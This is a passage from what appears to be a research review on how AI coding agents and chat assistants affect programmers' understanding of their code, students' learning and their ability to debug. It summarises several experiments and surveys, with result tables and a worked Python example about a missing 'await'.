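| Asked the agent to explain the project | 6 | 64% |
| Copied the task's requirements | 25 | 65% |
| Asked for repeated fixes | 5 | 69% |
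| Translated requirements into technical terms | 9 | 74% |
| **Reviewing** | | |
| Sent another prompt, accepting changes automatically | 6 | 61.5% |
| Overrode or rejected changes | 15 | 66% |
| Accepted all changes at once | 20 | 66% |
| Accepted changes file by file | 7 | 77.7% |

Students who accepted changes file by file scored 16 points higher than those who let the system accept them automatically, but still below the average for chatbot users. Balepur and colleagues conclude that current methods of reviewing an agent's work may never replace writing code as a way to understand it. They may be right, but seven students in one session are limited evidence.

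The researchers call these comparisons exploratory, with good reason. Students chose their own habits, as in the Trio experiment, and those who reviewed each file had also scored higher on the background quiz, 71% against 60%. In the researchers' regression, each extra point on that quiz was associated with about half a point more comprehension. Background knowledge would therefore account for roughly a third of the 16-point gap, and diligence might account for some of the rest.

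The results for prompting are weaker still. The paper reports that students who copied the requirements had the lowest comprehension, but in its figures, those who asked for explanations scored slightly lower. In the Trio experiment, people who asked for explanations tended to do well. The six students who did so here had slightly better background scores than those who copied the requirements, so poor preparation doesn't explain their result, but chance easily could in a group of six.

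Professional developers don't always understand the code they accept from agents either. In the survey reported in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), developers who found it more demanding to monitor agents and deal with their interruptions agreed more strongly that they had approved code they didn't fully understand. Fatigue may lead reviewers to approve such code, but developers who understand less may also find monitoring harder.

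### Students knew, and preferred the agent anyway

Agent users rated their understanding lower than chatbot users did, and across both groups, students' ratings rose with their measured scores. This seems to conflict with the idea that developers don't notice comprehension debt until they need to change something. Oertel and colleagues found a similar relationship in their experiment with planted errors, where participants took about 20% less time per error for each extra point they gave their own understanding on a five-point scale. In both experiments, however, the researchers asked participants to rate their understanding of a short piece of code they had just finished. People who move straight on to the next task may never consider how well they understood the last one.

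Students knew that they understood less with the agent, but they still wanted to use it. When asked what they would like for future tasks, even the chatbot users rated an agent at 3.9 out of 5 and the chatbot at 2.7. They gave the highest rating, 4.1, to being able to switch between the two. The chatbot was unusually unhelpful, which partly explains these ratings, but students also liked how quick and easy the agent was. One wrote, "I didn't have to think at all." Another rarely reviewed the agent's changes despite expecting this to be harmful in the long run, and a third asked what the point of learning was "when the AI can build it out for you".

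These students had little reason to care whether they understood their code, since they were working for course credit on a game they would never need again. But if people choose the agent knowing that it reduces their understanding, telling them so probably won't change much.

### Agents compared with ordinary assistants

Other experiments have compared agents with tools that programmers actually use, but none has measured understanding as thoroughly. In *Code with Me or for Me?* (Chen, Talwalkar and colleagues, 2025), 20 students, most of them with several years of professional programming experience, worked on realistic tasks, such as fixing a bug in a widely used Python library. Each spent 40 minutes with GitHub Copilot, an assistant that completes code and answers questions, and 40 minutes with OpenHands, an agent. All of them used Copilot regularly, but none had used an agent before.

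With Copilot, 25% of participants solved their task correctly, compared with 60% with the agent. Those who succeeded spent an average of 25.1 minutes of their own time with Copilot and 12.5 minutes with the agent. These averages cover only about five and twelve people, and the two groups may not have been equally able. The agent's average rose to 27.9 minutes when its own working time was included, so it saved people effort but did not finish tasks sooner.

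When participants compared the two, 55% said they understood Copilot's output better, but the overall preference was not quite statistically significant (*p* = 0.07). One participant said Copilot's "bad code and errors" helped them understand the changes, which is similar to the explanation Shen and Tamkin proposed for their results. Another participant asked the agent whether the code could have been simpler, since it had created ten files with more than a thousand lines each. These are impressions rather than test scores, but they are consistent with the web game experiment, and the weaker tool here was an ordinary commercial product.

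Appelt and Glauben (2026) compared two modes of Copilot in *From Assistants to Agents*: one that answers questions and one that acts as an agent. The 24 developers in the study worked on tasks in an existing program that was new to them. The agent cut the average time by 61.7% and participants' ratings of their workload by 57.4%, but did not significantly improve correctness. Appelt and Glauben saw developers shift from active collaboration to passive supervision, and worry that this could erode skills. They measured productivity, workload and behavior rather than skill, so the loss of skill is a prediction.

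None of these experiments includes people working without AI. The experiment by Oertel and colleagues does, and it also tested participants on code they had never seen. After adjusting for differences between participants and tasks, people needed about 33 seconds to find each planted error in code they had written themselves, 42 in code they had produced with the chat assistant and 87 in unfamiliar code. So by this measure, people's understanding of code they produced through chat was much closer to their understanding of code they wrote than of code they had never seen.

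It would be useful to know where an agent's code falls on that scale. Chat users in that experiment still had to explain the problem, fit the answer into the program and try again when it failed, and an agent removes much of this work. Nine of the 33 people interviewed said that AI-generated code usually feels more like unfamiliar code to them. An experiment that compared all four conditions (self-written, chat, agent and unseen) could show whether programmers who use agents find their own code as unfamiliar as code they have never seen.

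### Experienced developers in an unfamiliar codebase

In *Beyond the Prompt*, Qiao, Haque and Hundhausen (2026) watched ten professional developers, with an average of 6.5 years' experience, use an agent on a task closer to real work than the web game. The developers had up to two hours and 15 minutes to add features to a web application for golf competitions, which had about 67,000 lines of code and was new to all of them. They used Copilot with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, a much newer model than the one in the web game experiment.

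The researchers measured performance by how many of 136 automated tests the finished code passed. To measure understanding, they asked developers to explain their process and their solution, then checked each explanation of the solution against the developer's submitted code. The maximum score over the first two tasks was 14.

Eight of the ten developers were in the same half of the group for both performance and understanding. The four in the top half on both averaged 104.5 tests passed and 10.8 for understanding, while the four in the bottom half on both averaged 43.5 and 8.5. Of the other two, one passed 112 tests but scored zero for understanding, explaining, "No understanding; I didn't really look at any files." The other passed only 31 tests but scored 10 for understanding. Experience evidently doesn't guarantee that a developer will understand what an agent has built, although most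 of these developers could give a reasonable account of it.

The two exceptions also worked differently from each other. The first asked the agent to check its own work in nearly 30% of prompts and spent 12% of the session watching it. The second rarely asked for checks, spent 38% of the session watching the agent and tested on the command line more than the others did. More generally, developers with better understanding tended to watch the agent more and ask it for fewer checks.

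Reading code does not show the same pattern. The four developers who did well on both measures had code open for only 1.5% of the session. The four who did poorly on both spent more time reading code, though mostly because of one person. They also spent the most time reviewing the agent's changes. This seems to conflict with the better scores of the students who reviewed file by file. Perhaps developers can learn enough from an agent's account of its work to explain a change in general terms, but need to read particular lines to recognize them later. Or developers may have turned to the code because they were stuck. A sample of ten people is too small to settle the question, and as Qiao and colleagues point out, a screen recording can't show what someone is paying attention to. The study also had no group working without an agent, so it can't show whether these developers would have understood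 more had they written the code themselves.

### Better agents and larger projects

GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, and the agents that programmers use in late 2026 are far more capable. A current one could probably build the whole game from a single prompt. Students would have even less reason to look at the code, since some presumably learned about it when something went wrong. But newer agents may also write clearer code and explain it better. Students in the web game experiment said that helpful comments and well-named functions made their code easier to extend. Yet agent users whose files had fewer lines and a smaller share of comments understood their code better, so more explanation inside the code may not help. The developer who understood nothing after passing 112 tests was using a newer model, which suggests that better agents alone won't solve the problem.

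The game was also small enough for a student to read all of its code in a few minutes, and people may read a much smaller share of a larger project. *Is This Code Mine?* (2026) surveyed 33 students whose agents had written both the specification and the code. The median student had read 30% of the generated code before committing it (saving it to the project's record). 61% didn't know where each feature was implemented, and 55% said they couldn't modify the code without the agent. Of the 17 who felt responsible for the code's defects, six said they couldn't modify it without the agent. These figures are self-reported, but the agreement between ratings and scores in the web game experiment suggests they may be fairly accurate.

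Professionals who must maintain a program for years have more reason than students to learn how it works, and more experience to draw on. They also have deadlines and far more code to review. The web game experiment can't show whether these advantages outweigh the pressures, or whether an agent user's understanding would catch up after weeks of work on the same program.

The experiment also does not show whether the agent users learned less about web programming in general. Balepur and colleagues chose their background questions from a larger set so they could later test the same students with new ones, but they have not reported doing so.

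## Programming students: better assignments, little or no gain in unaided tests

The Trio experiment tested people who could already program. A loss of skill would matter more for students, who are still learning. AI usually improves the code they hand in. On later tests without AI, students who have used it do worse than those who haven't in some experiments, about as well in others and occasionally better.

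### The New South Wales experiment

Bergh and Vassar's experiment at the University of New South Wales found one of the clearer losses. Its 55 students, nearly all with at most a year's experience of C, had 30 minutes to fill in the missing parts of three short C programs, using either ChatGPT or Google search with its AI features switched off. The ChatGPT group wrote better code but scored 12 points lower on a ten-question quiz straight afterwards and 13 points lower after 48 hours. The effect sizes for the two quizzes, *g* = 0.71 and 0.77, are close to the 0.74 in the Trio experiment and about as uncertain, because the two experiments had groups of similar size.

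Both groups forgot at a similar rate, so the gap must have arisen during the work, unless the search group already knew more C. Students reported their experience beforehand but took no test. The slow forgetting may not be typical of coursework, because students knew a follow-up was coming and both quizzes used the same questions, so the first gave them some retrieval practice.

The ChatGPT users also spent less time with the code, about 16 minutes compared with 24 for the search group. On the hardest task they averaged six minutes and the search group eleven, and three of them finished it in under a minute. Both groups reported that the tasks were getting harder, but mental effort rose more in the search group. Bergh and Vassar acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of thinking harder from that of spending longer. The distinction matters because a student who saves eight minutes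 could use them to study the answer, but extra time may not do much for someone who never engages with the problem.

ChatGPT users said on average that 45% of their submitted code was their own, while the search group said 81%. Answers in the ChatGPT group varied widely (the standard deviation was 39 points), so the average probably describes few of its members. Fifteen of the 29 ChatGPT users pasted in the instructions or starter code and accepted its output. The other 14 wrote code themselves and used ChatGPT to check or debug it. Bergh and Vassar had not planned to study this difference, and students chose for themselves how to work, so the experiment can't show whether the second approach protects learning.

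The quiz partly tested students' memory of their own solutions, which is different from programming skill. One question asked only for a line of the submitted code, and it accounts for about a quarter of the gap between the groups, by a rough calculation from the published counts. Without that question, a difference of about ten points remains, but some of the other questions also concerned details of the solutions. The experiment is fairly convincing evidence that students who used ChatGPT knew less afterward about what they had submitted. It is weaker evidence about whether they could write the next program alone, because the experiment didn't test that.

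### Ten studies combined

*A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues, 2026) combined ten studies of people learning to program, with 1,069 participants. Each study compared exam scores after learning with or without AI. In seven studies, nobody could use AI in the exam. In the other three, the students who had learned with AI could also use it in the exam.

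| Exam | Studies | Effect of AI (*g*) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All exams | 10 | 0.14 | −0.18 to 0.47 |
| AI allowed | 3 | 0.76 | 0.24 to 1.28 |
| AI not allowed | 7 | −0.06 | −0.36 to 0.24 |

The overall effect is small and could easily be due to chance. It comes from the exams that allowed AI, so they measured how well students did with help. When students had to work without AI, those who had learned with it did about as well as those who had learned without it.

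The effect of −0.06 is too close to zero to distinguish from chance (*p* = 0.674), so it doesn't prove that AI does harm. It doesn't show that AI is harmless either, because the interval includes both a small average benefit and a loss of about a third of a standard deviation, which teachers would care about. An average loss as large as the one in the Trio experiment looks unlikely. The 0.76 also calls for some caution, because Maier and colleagues rated all three studies behind it as having a high or critical risk of bias.

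These averages also combine very different studies. Six took place at universities, two in high schools, one in a middle school and one with a mix of school ages. Seven lasted less than ten weeks and three lasted longer. The paper describes four as experiments and six as quasi-experiments, in which AI use was not assigned at random, but its table of bias ratings implies that six were randomized and four were not.

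The results varied much more than chance would produce. Maier and colleagues estimate that the true effects had a standard deviation of about 0.5 across studies, so AI may well have helped in some courses and hurt in others. Whether the exam allowed AI explained a little under half of this variation. Educational level, study length, programming language and randomization explained none of it, but with only eleven results (two from the same study), such comparisons can easily miss real differences.

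Many studies also didn't control who used AI, according to Maier and colleagues, so these studies compare students who were supposed to use it with students who weren't. As in Shen and Tamkin's first two pilots, some of the comparison group probably used AI anyway, which would make any effect look smaller than it was.

### Trials that found no loss

*The Dissociation of Performance and Learning in AI-Supported Programming Education* (2026) describes a trial at the Technical University of Munich that was five times the size of Bergh and Vassar's experiment. Researchers led by Patrick Bassner gave 275 students a programming task and one of three kinds of help: ChatGPT, an AI tutor that gave hints but no full solutions, or ordinary web resources. Both AI groups did significantly better on the task and felt less frustrated, but the three groups did not differ significantly in conceptual understanding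 or code comprehension.

In its summary, the university also warns that the ease of using ChatGPT hides "less learning". The trial did not find this, and the title of the researchers' journal article includes the words "same learning", though the warning may be true in the long run. If the three groups were about equal in size, the trial would probably have detected a difference of 0.4 standard deviations but could easily have missed one of 0.2.

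Differences between the tests may partly explain why the New South Wales students had a measurable loss and the Munich students did not. The Munich researchers tested understanding, while many of the New South Wales questions depended on memory of a particular solution, which people who had accepted someone else's code would naturally lack. But this can't explain the Trio result, because that quiz tested understanding of how the library works. AI may do more harm when all the relevant concepts are new and the task is the only chance to learn them, though no one seems to have tested that.

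An earlier trial produced a similar result with much younger learners. In *Studying the effect of AI Code Generators on Supporting Novice Learners*, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2023) had 33 young novices work through 45 Python tasks with Codex, an early code generator from OpenAI, while 36 others did the same tasks without it. The Codex group's scores were 1.8 times as high, according to a later review, *Teaching with AI* (2025). Bergh and Vassar note in their review that tests taken immediately afterwards and a week later found no significant effect on the children's retention. Children who had used Codex were also more eager to continue learning to program. A beginner who keeps going will eventually learn more than one who gives up, but an hour-long experiment can't measure that benefit.

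The trial used Codex, which is now obsolete, and Maier and colleagues rated the trial's risk of bias as high. It is also one of the ten trials in their meta-analysis, so it doesn't add independent support to their average. It is still useful as an early case in which AI greatly improved the work children did with it, without measurably reducing what they retained.

At least one small experiment favors AI. In *ChatGPT in Introductory Programming* (2025), two groups of students took turns using ChatGPT on two assignments and answered questions about programming concepts after each. Total scores did not differ significantly after the first assignment. After the second, the ChatGPT group did better, but the difference was barely significant (*p* = 0.0457). That group had done the first assignment without ChatGPT and may have benefited from starting unaided, or its students may have been stronger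 to begin with. On one question about the uses of functions, 92% of the ChatGPT group answered correctly and none of the others did, which looks more like a quirk of the question or the assignment than a difference in understanding.

### Stronger and weaker students

Averages could hide a benefit to good students and a loss to struggling ones. Prather and colleagues raised this possibility in *The Widening Gap* (2024), an early study that used eye tracking to observe novices programming with AI. Bergh and Vassar summarize this line of research as showing that more capable learners question the AI's suggestions and fit them into their own reasoning, while struggling learners tend to accept them uncritically and come to depend on the tool. Some also overestimate their understanding. The eye-tracking study recorded how students worked but did not test whether the gap between them widened once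 the AI was removed.

In *Examining the Usage of Generative AI Models in Student Learning Activities*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2025) compared 12 beginners and 12 intermediate students at a Canadian university. Everyone watched a ten-minute video about the "dynamic sliding window", a method for searching through a list efficiently, and then had half an hour to solve a problem with it. Half of the students at each level could use ChatGPT, running the now outdated GPT-3.5, and the others could use ordinary websites. The researchers ran 500 automated tests on each solution. They also asked students to explain their solution and how it related to the video, and rated each answer as showing strong, partial or weak understanding.

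| Group (six students each) | Average tests passed | Weak understanding of own solution | Weak understanding of the concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginners with ChatGPT | 411 | 4 | 3 |
| Beginners without | 81 | 1 | 1 |
| Intermediates with ChatGPT | 291 | 3 | 3 |
| Intermediates without | 291 | 0 | 0 |

Beginners could barely write a working solution without ChatGPT, but with it they scored higher than any other group, including students with years more experience. ChatGPT made no difference to the intermediate students' scores. Someone marking only the finished code would have concluded that the beginners with ChatGPT were the best programmers in the study, although four of the six couldn't explain what they had submitted. Similarly, in the web game experiment, the agent users' background knowledge wasn't clearly related to how well their first game worked.

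Students at both levels gave weaker explanations with ChatGPT. Seven of the twelve ChatGPT users had a weak understanding of their own solution, compared with one of the twelve without it. Chen, Jiang and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT may have helped beginners with the concept, because one beginner with it reached a strong understanding and none without it did. But three beginners with ChatGPT had a weak understanding, compared with one without, so the evidence for a benefit is poor.

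This is thin evidence of a widening gap. The loss was, if anything, slightly more consistent among the intermediate students, although with six people in each group the difference means little. The ratings also depended on students explaining their own solutions, which penalizes anyone who let the AI write one. An answer such as "Let ChatGPT write the solution" counts as weak, but it doesn't show that the student couldn't have understood the method.

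The researchers also found that limiting their use of ChatGPT did not guarantee that students learned. Six students pasted in the whole problem, got a complete solution and passed an average of 495 tests. The other six asked for code piece by piece and passed an average of 207. Some of these six started with a mistaken plan, and ChatGPT helped them carry it out. One didn't want it "to solve the entire problem for me" but never asked about the concept, and ended up with neither a working solution nor a good understanding. The only ChatGPT user to show a strong understanding had taken a complete solution, then asked for detailed explanations and read them carefully.

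Chen, Jiang and colleagues think it matters when students began programming. Most of the intermediate students began in 2021 or earlier, before ChatGPT, while the beginners may have met AI before they had any habit of solving problems without it. This is plausible, and Bergh and Vassar saw possible signs of it when a few students in their search group typed questions into Google as though it were a chatbot. But the intermediate students had also taken more courses, so the study can't separate the effect of learning before AI from the effect of having learned more.

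### Grades and exams in real courses

Course records, which cover many more students than experiments do and for much longer, show that grades for unsupervised work have risen. At a large research university in Texas, the share of A grades in courses with a lot of writing and programming assignments rose by 13 percentage points after ChatGPT came out. The increase was 16 points larger in courses that relied heavily on homework than in those that relied more on supervised exams. These figures come from a University of California, Berkeley study of more than 500,000 grades, described in The Decoder's *Grades dropped from 96 to 48 percent*. (The headline refers to a different case, in which a Brown University professor made students take an exam without AI.)

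Times Higher Education's *Grade inflation much higher in 'AI-exposed' degrees*, apparently reporting on the same study, adds that grades on in-person exams did not inflate as much. The study's author, Chirikov, suggests that AI is replacing students' own effort where teachers can't watch them work. If students had become better programmers and writers, their exam grades should have risen as well. The comparison mainly shows that homework grades have become a poorer guide to what students can do alone. It doesn't show that students now know less than earlier students did.

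Exam scores in one introductory programming course changed little when its teachers began to allow AI. *Allowing Generative AI in CS1 with Code Review Interviews* (2026) compares that version of the course with the fall 2023 and fall 2024 versions. Students in the new version averaged about 2% higher on the first exam than either earlier group. On the second exam, they scored nearly the same as the 2023 group and about 2% higher than the 2024 group. None of these differences was statistically significant.

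This is mildly reassuring, but the teachers also introduced interviews about students' code and a "flipped" classroom, in which students study new material before class and practise during it, at the same time. Either change could have offset a loss caused by AI. ChatGPT was also available throughout 2023 and 2024, whatever the course rules were, so the earlier groups aren't a pre-AI baseline.

Two other courses have records that go back further, but they cover assignments and projects rather than exams. *Three Years with Classroom AI in Introductory Programming* (2026) found no significant difference in assignment scores between a group taught before generative AI and later groups, and final grades were broadly similar. Students could resubmit their work until it passed every test, so nearly everyone scored highly. Even before AI, they could get help from teaching assistants, friends or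 the web.

*Changes in Coding Behavior and Performance Since the Introduction of LLMs* (2026) reports a slight drop in individual project scores after the fall of 2022. The median student still scores about 60 out of 63.7, so any benefit from AI would be hard to see. Median scores for team projects, which used to fluctuate between 150 and 200 out of 235, have stayed around 200 since the spring of 2023. AI could explain either trend, but project scores don't measure what students can do without it.

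Even a clear fall in supervised exam scores could have several causes. Bendell (2026), in *UC students are increasingly failing introductory math courses*, reports that the number of first-year students failing introductory math at the University of California has doubled in five years. Students who arrive with weaker math would probably struggle more in programming courses, with or without AI. Those five years also include students whose schooling the pandemic disrupted. Students on every campus can use the same AI tools, yet Santa Barbara reported the lowest failure rate, so local differences in admissions, teaching or grading presumably matter too.

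Programming courses have the same problem, since the exams and the mix of students change from year to year. A more convincing study would test several years of students when they arrived, then give each year's group the same supervised exam questions. It would still be hard to separate the effect of AI from everything else that changed over those years, unless some classes could be kept from using it.

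## Debugging code that an AI wrote

Of the skills that programming exams test, debugging is probably the one that people supervising an AI need most, because some faults get past any reviewer and appear only when the program runs. Most studies of AI and debugging measure how well people fix bugs with AI's help or fix code that AI wrote. Only a later test without AI can show whether using it weakens a person's own ability to debug. In one of the few experiments to include such a test, novices who had built a web app with unrestricted AI were much less likely to repair it without AI than novices who had written theirs by hand.

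### The procedure

Debugging starts when a program does something it shouldn't. The programmer first finds a way to reproduce the failure on demand. She then forms a hypothesis about the cause, works out what else would be true if it were right, and runs the program or reads the code to check. If the evidence contradicts the hypothesis, she revises it and tries again. Once she finds the cause, she fixes it and confirms that the failure is gone and that she hasn't broken anything else.

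Zeller's *Scientific Debugging* treats debugging as the scientific method applied to programs. In one example, a small program should print "11 14" but prints "0 11", which refutes the hypothesis that the program works. Programmers may repeat the process of forming and testing hypotheses many times. *Theory of Troubleshooting* (Starr and Storey, 2026) cites a study of live-streamed programming in which developers edited and ran their code an average of seven times before fixing a defect. It also cites research by Vessey showing that experts often start without a hypothesis and instead compare what the program does with their mental picture of what it should do.

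*Analysis of a Process for Introductory Debugging* (2021) lists three things a programmer has to know to debug a program: how the programming language works, what the program is for, and how it achieves that purpose. Knowing the purpose lets the programmer recognize a failure and judge a repair. Hypotheses about the cause come mostly from knowing the language and how the program works. Gathering evidence also takes some skill with tools, such as tests or debugging software that pauses a program so the programmer can inspect it.

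Finding the cause is usually the hard part of debugging. Students in *Debugging From the Student Perspective* reported that finding bugs was harder than fixing them, and the study calls hypothesizing about causes an underdeveloped skill. Even when the fix is a single word, the cause may be far from the symptom, in code that ran minutes earlier or that someone else wrote, and a larger program has more places to look.

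### A missing "await"

Suppose an AI wrote this timer, which should print a number every second:

```python
import trio

async def timer():
    for second in range(3):
        print(second)
        trio.sleep(1)

trio.run(timer)
```

The code prints 0, 1 and 2 all at once and stops. Python also prints the warning "coroutine 'sleep' was never awaited" with the line number, so this bug is unusually easy to locate.

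A programmer tracing the fault runs the timer again and gets the same result. She suspects the pause is too short and changes the 1 to 10, but the program doesn't slow down, so the pause isn't happening at all. The warning mentions a coroutine, so she prints the result of `trio.sleep(1)` and gets a coroutine object. The call only creates this object, and the pause doesn't run until the object is awaited. She changes the line to `await trio.sleep(1)`, and the numbers appear a second apart.

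She still has to check the repair. Other functions should be able to run while the timer waits, so she runs a second one alongside it and sees the two take turns. The check would have failed if she had used Python's ordinary pause, `time.sleep(1)`, instead. The numbers would have appeared at the right speed and the warning would have disappeared, but everything else in the program would have frozen during each pause.

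Another programmer pastes the warning into an assistant, which correctly adds the missing `await`, and he is done in a few seconds. Afterwards he knows that the timer works, and perhaps that this warning means he should add `await`. He doesn't know what the call did without `await` unless he asked for an explanation and read it.

The difference might show up months later, if an AI writes `if has_paid(order):` for an online shop and again leaves out the `await`. Python treats a coroutine object as true, so the shop ships every order, paid or not. Nobody reads the warning in the server log, and the first sign of trouble is a complaint from the accounts department. The programmer who traced the timer bug has a fair chance of guessing the cause. The one who pasted that bug into an assistant has only the complaint to give it this time. A good assistant with access to the code might well find this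 bug too, so his lack of knowledge would matter mainly when the assistant was wrong and he had to notice.

The example is invented, but it fits the Trio experiment, where the gap between the groups was widest on the debugging questions.

### Fixing bugs with an assistant's help

In *Do AI models help produce verified bug fixes?*, Huang, Mustafin and colleagues (2025) gave 25 volunteers up to two hours to fix nine faulty programs. Ten volunteers could use GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, and 15 worked without AI. Neither group could search the web. The programs were in Eiffel, a language that lets programmers state what each piece of code must guarantee, and a tool called AutoProof tried to prove mathematically that each repair met those guarantees. This is a much stricter check than running a few tests, which a wrong repair can pass by luck.

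The group without AI solved more tasks and submitted fewer wrong repairs. Nobody with AI solved the hardest task, a faulty search through a sorted list. AI users also spent a lot of time on tasks they never solved, partly because they got stuck in patterns the researchers call "hallucination loops". The model suggested a plausible repair, AutoProof rejected it, and the person kept asking for changes or making small ones without understanding why it had failed. Because they had no hypothesis about the cause, they learned very little from each failure.

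Novices were an exception, solving clearly more tasks with AI than without it, while experienced programmers did somewhat better without it. Experienced AI users averaged about five prompts and inexperienced ones 25. But dividing ten AI users by experience leaves only a handful in each category, so Huang and colleagues rightly avoid statistical tests. Four other volunteers assigned to the AI group never took part, which may have made the two groups less alike.

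The experiment is also badly out of date as a guide to what AI can do. *Do Coding Agents Still Need a Debugger?* (2026) tested newer models on more than 3,600 programs with planted faults. The models located the faults so accurately that a debugger could add very little, and when using one was optional, the agents hardly ever stepped through the code. With a current model, the AI group would probably have won easily, especially if the model could run AutoProof itself. Hallucination loops may still occur with harder bugs, because people got into them when they couldn't tell that the model was wrong.

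Even with a better model, an experiment like this would measure only how well people perform with assistance. This one also doesn't show whether people find AI-written code harder to debug, because humans wrote or planted the bugs.

### Deliberately faulty AI code

Current models solve most beginners' exercises correctly, so students have little reason to look for mistakes. Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues (2026) therefore added mistakes deliberately in *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose*. Students in an introductory C course at the University of Auckland described a program in words, GPT-4o mini wrote it, and the system ran the code through hidden tests. If the code passed, the model added a small bug before the student saw it, such as counting every negative number twice or reversing a comparison so that a list came out in the wrong order. If the code failed, the student received it unchanged.

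Students could edit the code or send another prompt. The system managed to plant a bug in about 86% of correct answers, so most students eventually had to repair something by hand. The researchers analyzed 2,636 attempts by 917 students at five tasks. These are the results for the first answer in each attempt, when it was faulty:

| | Planted bug | Model's own mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Student edited the code first | 68% | 45% |
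| Student sent another prompt first | 31% | 52% |
| Next step succeeded | 90% | 51% |
| Next step succeeded, among those who edited | 92% | 63% |
| Median size of edit | 4 characters | 24 characters |

The 90% success rate includes cases in which the student repaired nothing. When a student sent another prompt, the researchers counted it as a success if the model's next answer was correct before the system planted a new bug in it. The 92% for students who edited the code is a better measure of repair, and it is high for beginners.

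Students had more trouble with the model's own mistakes. Many came from a wrong or incomplete description of the task, so fixing them could mean rethinking what the program should do. Sending a new prompt was therefore often sensible, but it gives students less practice at debugging. In another 2026 study, *Understanding Student Perceptions, Mistakes, and Debugging Approaches*, students whose prompts produced faulty code most often clarified the prompt. The paper describes tracing the code or reading the error messages as more beneficial.

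The Auckland study can't measure how many faults students would have found by themselves. Their instructions warned them to expect mistakes, and whenever the code was wrong the tests produced a failing case, so students started with a failure they could reproduce. Noticing a fault that no test catches is a different problem, and a common one with AI-written code. In a 2025 survey by the programming site Stack Overflow, reported in The Decoder's *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever but trust is slipping*, 66% of developers complained of AI solutions that were almost right.

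About 64% of the Auckland students agreed that they understood code they had written themselves better than code an AI had written, and fewer than 6% disagreed. This is only their opinion, but it is consistent with the experiment by Oertel and colleagues, in which people found planted errors faster in their own code. Even so, about half of the students said the bugs were easy to locate and fix, perhaps because the programs were short and the planted bugs were small.

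Many students thought the exercise was good practice. One compared running code in their head to solving chess puzzles. But Pădurean and colleagues had no comparison group working without planted bugs and gave no later test, so nobody knows whether the students became better at debugging.

### An easier start and a harder repair

Starr and Storey offer an explanation of why people might find AI-written code harder to debug. They interviewed 27 professional developers, more than half of them with over 20 years' experience, about problems they recently had to track down. They used the interviews to develop a theory of troubleshooting, their name for the mental work of explaining unexpected behavior.

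In this theory, troubleshooting begins with confusion. The program does something that doesn't fit the developer's mental model, so she tries small experiments, ideally changing one thing at a time, until she can explain it. Ruling out a possible cause counts as progress. She chooses what to try first using "experiential intuition", a feeling for where the trouble probably is. This intuition can mislead, and one developer described often solving the wrong problem because it looked like an old one, but without it developers run out of things to try. Being confused for a long time is also tiring, and several developers said they eventually stopped seeing what was in front of them.

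A programmer's intuition about a bug comes from familiarity with the particular code and general experience of how software breaks. Someone who writes a function line by line becomes familiar with it, so she often has an immediate hunch when it fails. If AI generates the function, she gets started sooner but lacks that familiarity, so she has a harder time when something goes wrong.

The evidence for this last step comes from two earlier studies of GitHub Copilot, with 24 and 20 participants, not from the interviews. In the larger study, by Vaithilingam and colleagues, Copilot saved about a minute on average, but three people using it failed to finish because they got stuck debugging. All 12 who tried to repair its code said this was harder than repairing their own. One of them had no "initial intuition about where the bugs might be".

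Both studies date from 2022 and 2023, when Copilot mainly completed code as people typed. Current agents can run their own code and fix many of their own bugs, so people using them may have to debug less often. The bugs that remain are presumably the ones the agent couldn't find, in code that the person knows even less well. *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026), a survey published in November, offers mixed evidence of this. Developers reported that when they worked with AI, they more often lost track of what their code was supposed to do and less often stepped through it with a debugger. They reported practically no change in finding and fixing bugs.

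A developer who lacks a hunch about one program has comprehension debt. Losing general experience would be more serious because it would affect the developer's work on every program. Developers seem to acquire that experience mainly by debugging. One developer told Starr and Storey that nobody teaches troubleshooting explicitly, and *A Think-Aloud Study of Novice Debugging* (Whalley, Settle and Luxton-Reilly, 2023) says that little is known about how to teach debugging effectively. If AI fixes most of the bugs that beginners used to struggle with, it is hard to see how else they would get the practice. Neither the interviews nor the Copilot studies tested this prediction.

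### Repairing one's own app without AI

*Mitigating "Epistemic Debt" in Generative AI-Scaffolded Novice Programming using Metacognitive Scripts* (Sankaranarayanan, 2026) came closer to testing it. The experiment gave 78 novices, who were undergraduates and recent graduates of coding bootcamps, up to 90 minutes to build a website where students could choose their courses. All knew some JavaScript, but none had worked professionally with React, the web programming library they had to use.

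One group wrote the code by hand, with React's documentation but no AI. Another could use Claude 3.5 Sonnet freely and insert its code with a click. A third had the same AI but had to explain each substantial piece of code before the editor would accept it. A second AI model graded each explanation and asked guiding questions until it was good enough.

Sankaranarayanan then switched off the AI and planted a bug in each participant's own app. The bug was a missing `await`, as in the timer example, but this time on the calls that saved a student's choice of course. The change also deleted the code that corrected the page if saving failed. A course would appear on the page and then vanish when the user refreshed the page. Participants had 30 minutes to find the cause and fix it.

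| Group (26 people each) | App's score on automated tests | Time spent building | Repaired the bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | 65% | 88 min | 18 |
| Unrestricted AI | 92% | 48 min | 6 |
| AI with required explanations | 89% | 65 min | 16 |

The people with unrestricted AI had built the best apps but were by far the worst at repairing them. They trailed the people who coded by hand by 46 percentage points (95% interval roughly 22 to 70), so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. They had particular trouble finding the fault, which was in the code that saved the data. Many kept examining the buttons and other visible parts of the page instead.

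But the people who coded by hand may have had an easier time finding the bug. Most ran out of time before finishing, and by one measure in the paper they had met only 42% of the requirements, so they probably had less code to search. The paper confirms that everyone in the two AI groups had a working enrollment feature before the bug went in, but doesn't confirm this for the people who coded by hand, so they may not all have faced the same problem.

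The two AI groups make a fairer comparison, because their apps were about equally complete. Requiring explanations raised the number of successful repairs from six to 16, a difference of 38 percentage points (95% interval roughly 14 to 63). But writing the explanations was close to practicing for the test. Participants had to explain in the editor how each piece of code handled "state updates", meaning changes to the data behind the page. One sample passing answer in the paper was that `await` makes the app wait for the database before updating the list of courses. Someone who had written that an hour earlier had a large advantage when the `await` was missing from the code they had to repair. The experiment is good evidence that explaining code helps people repair that code, but participants may not have become better at debugging in general.

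The six people who succeeded after using unrestricted AI had asked it for explanations 4.2 times on average, compared with 0.4 times for those who failed. As in the Trio experiment, participants chose whether to ask, so those who asked more may already have been stronger or more curious programmers.

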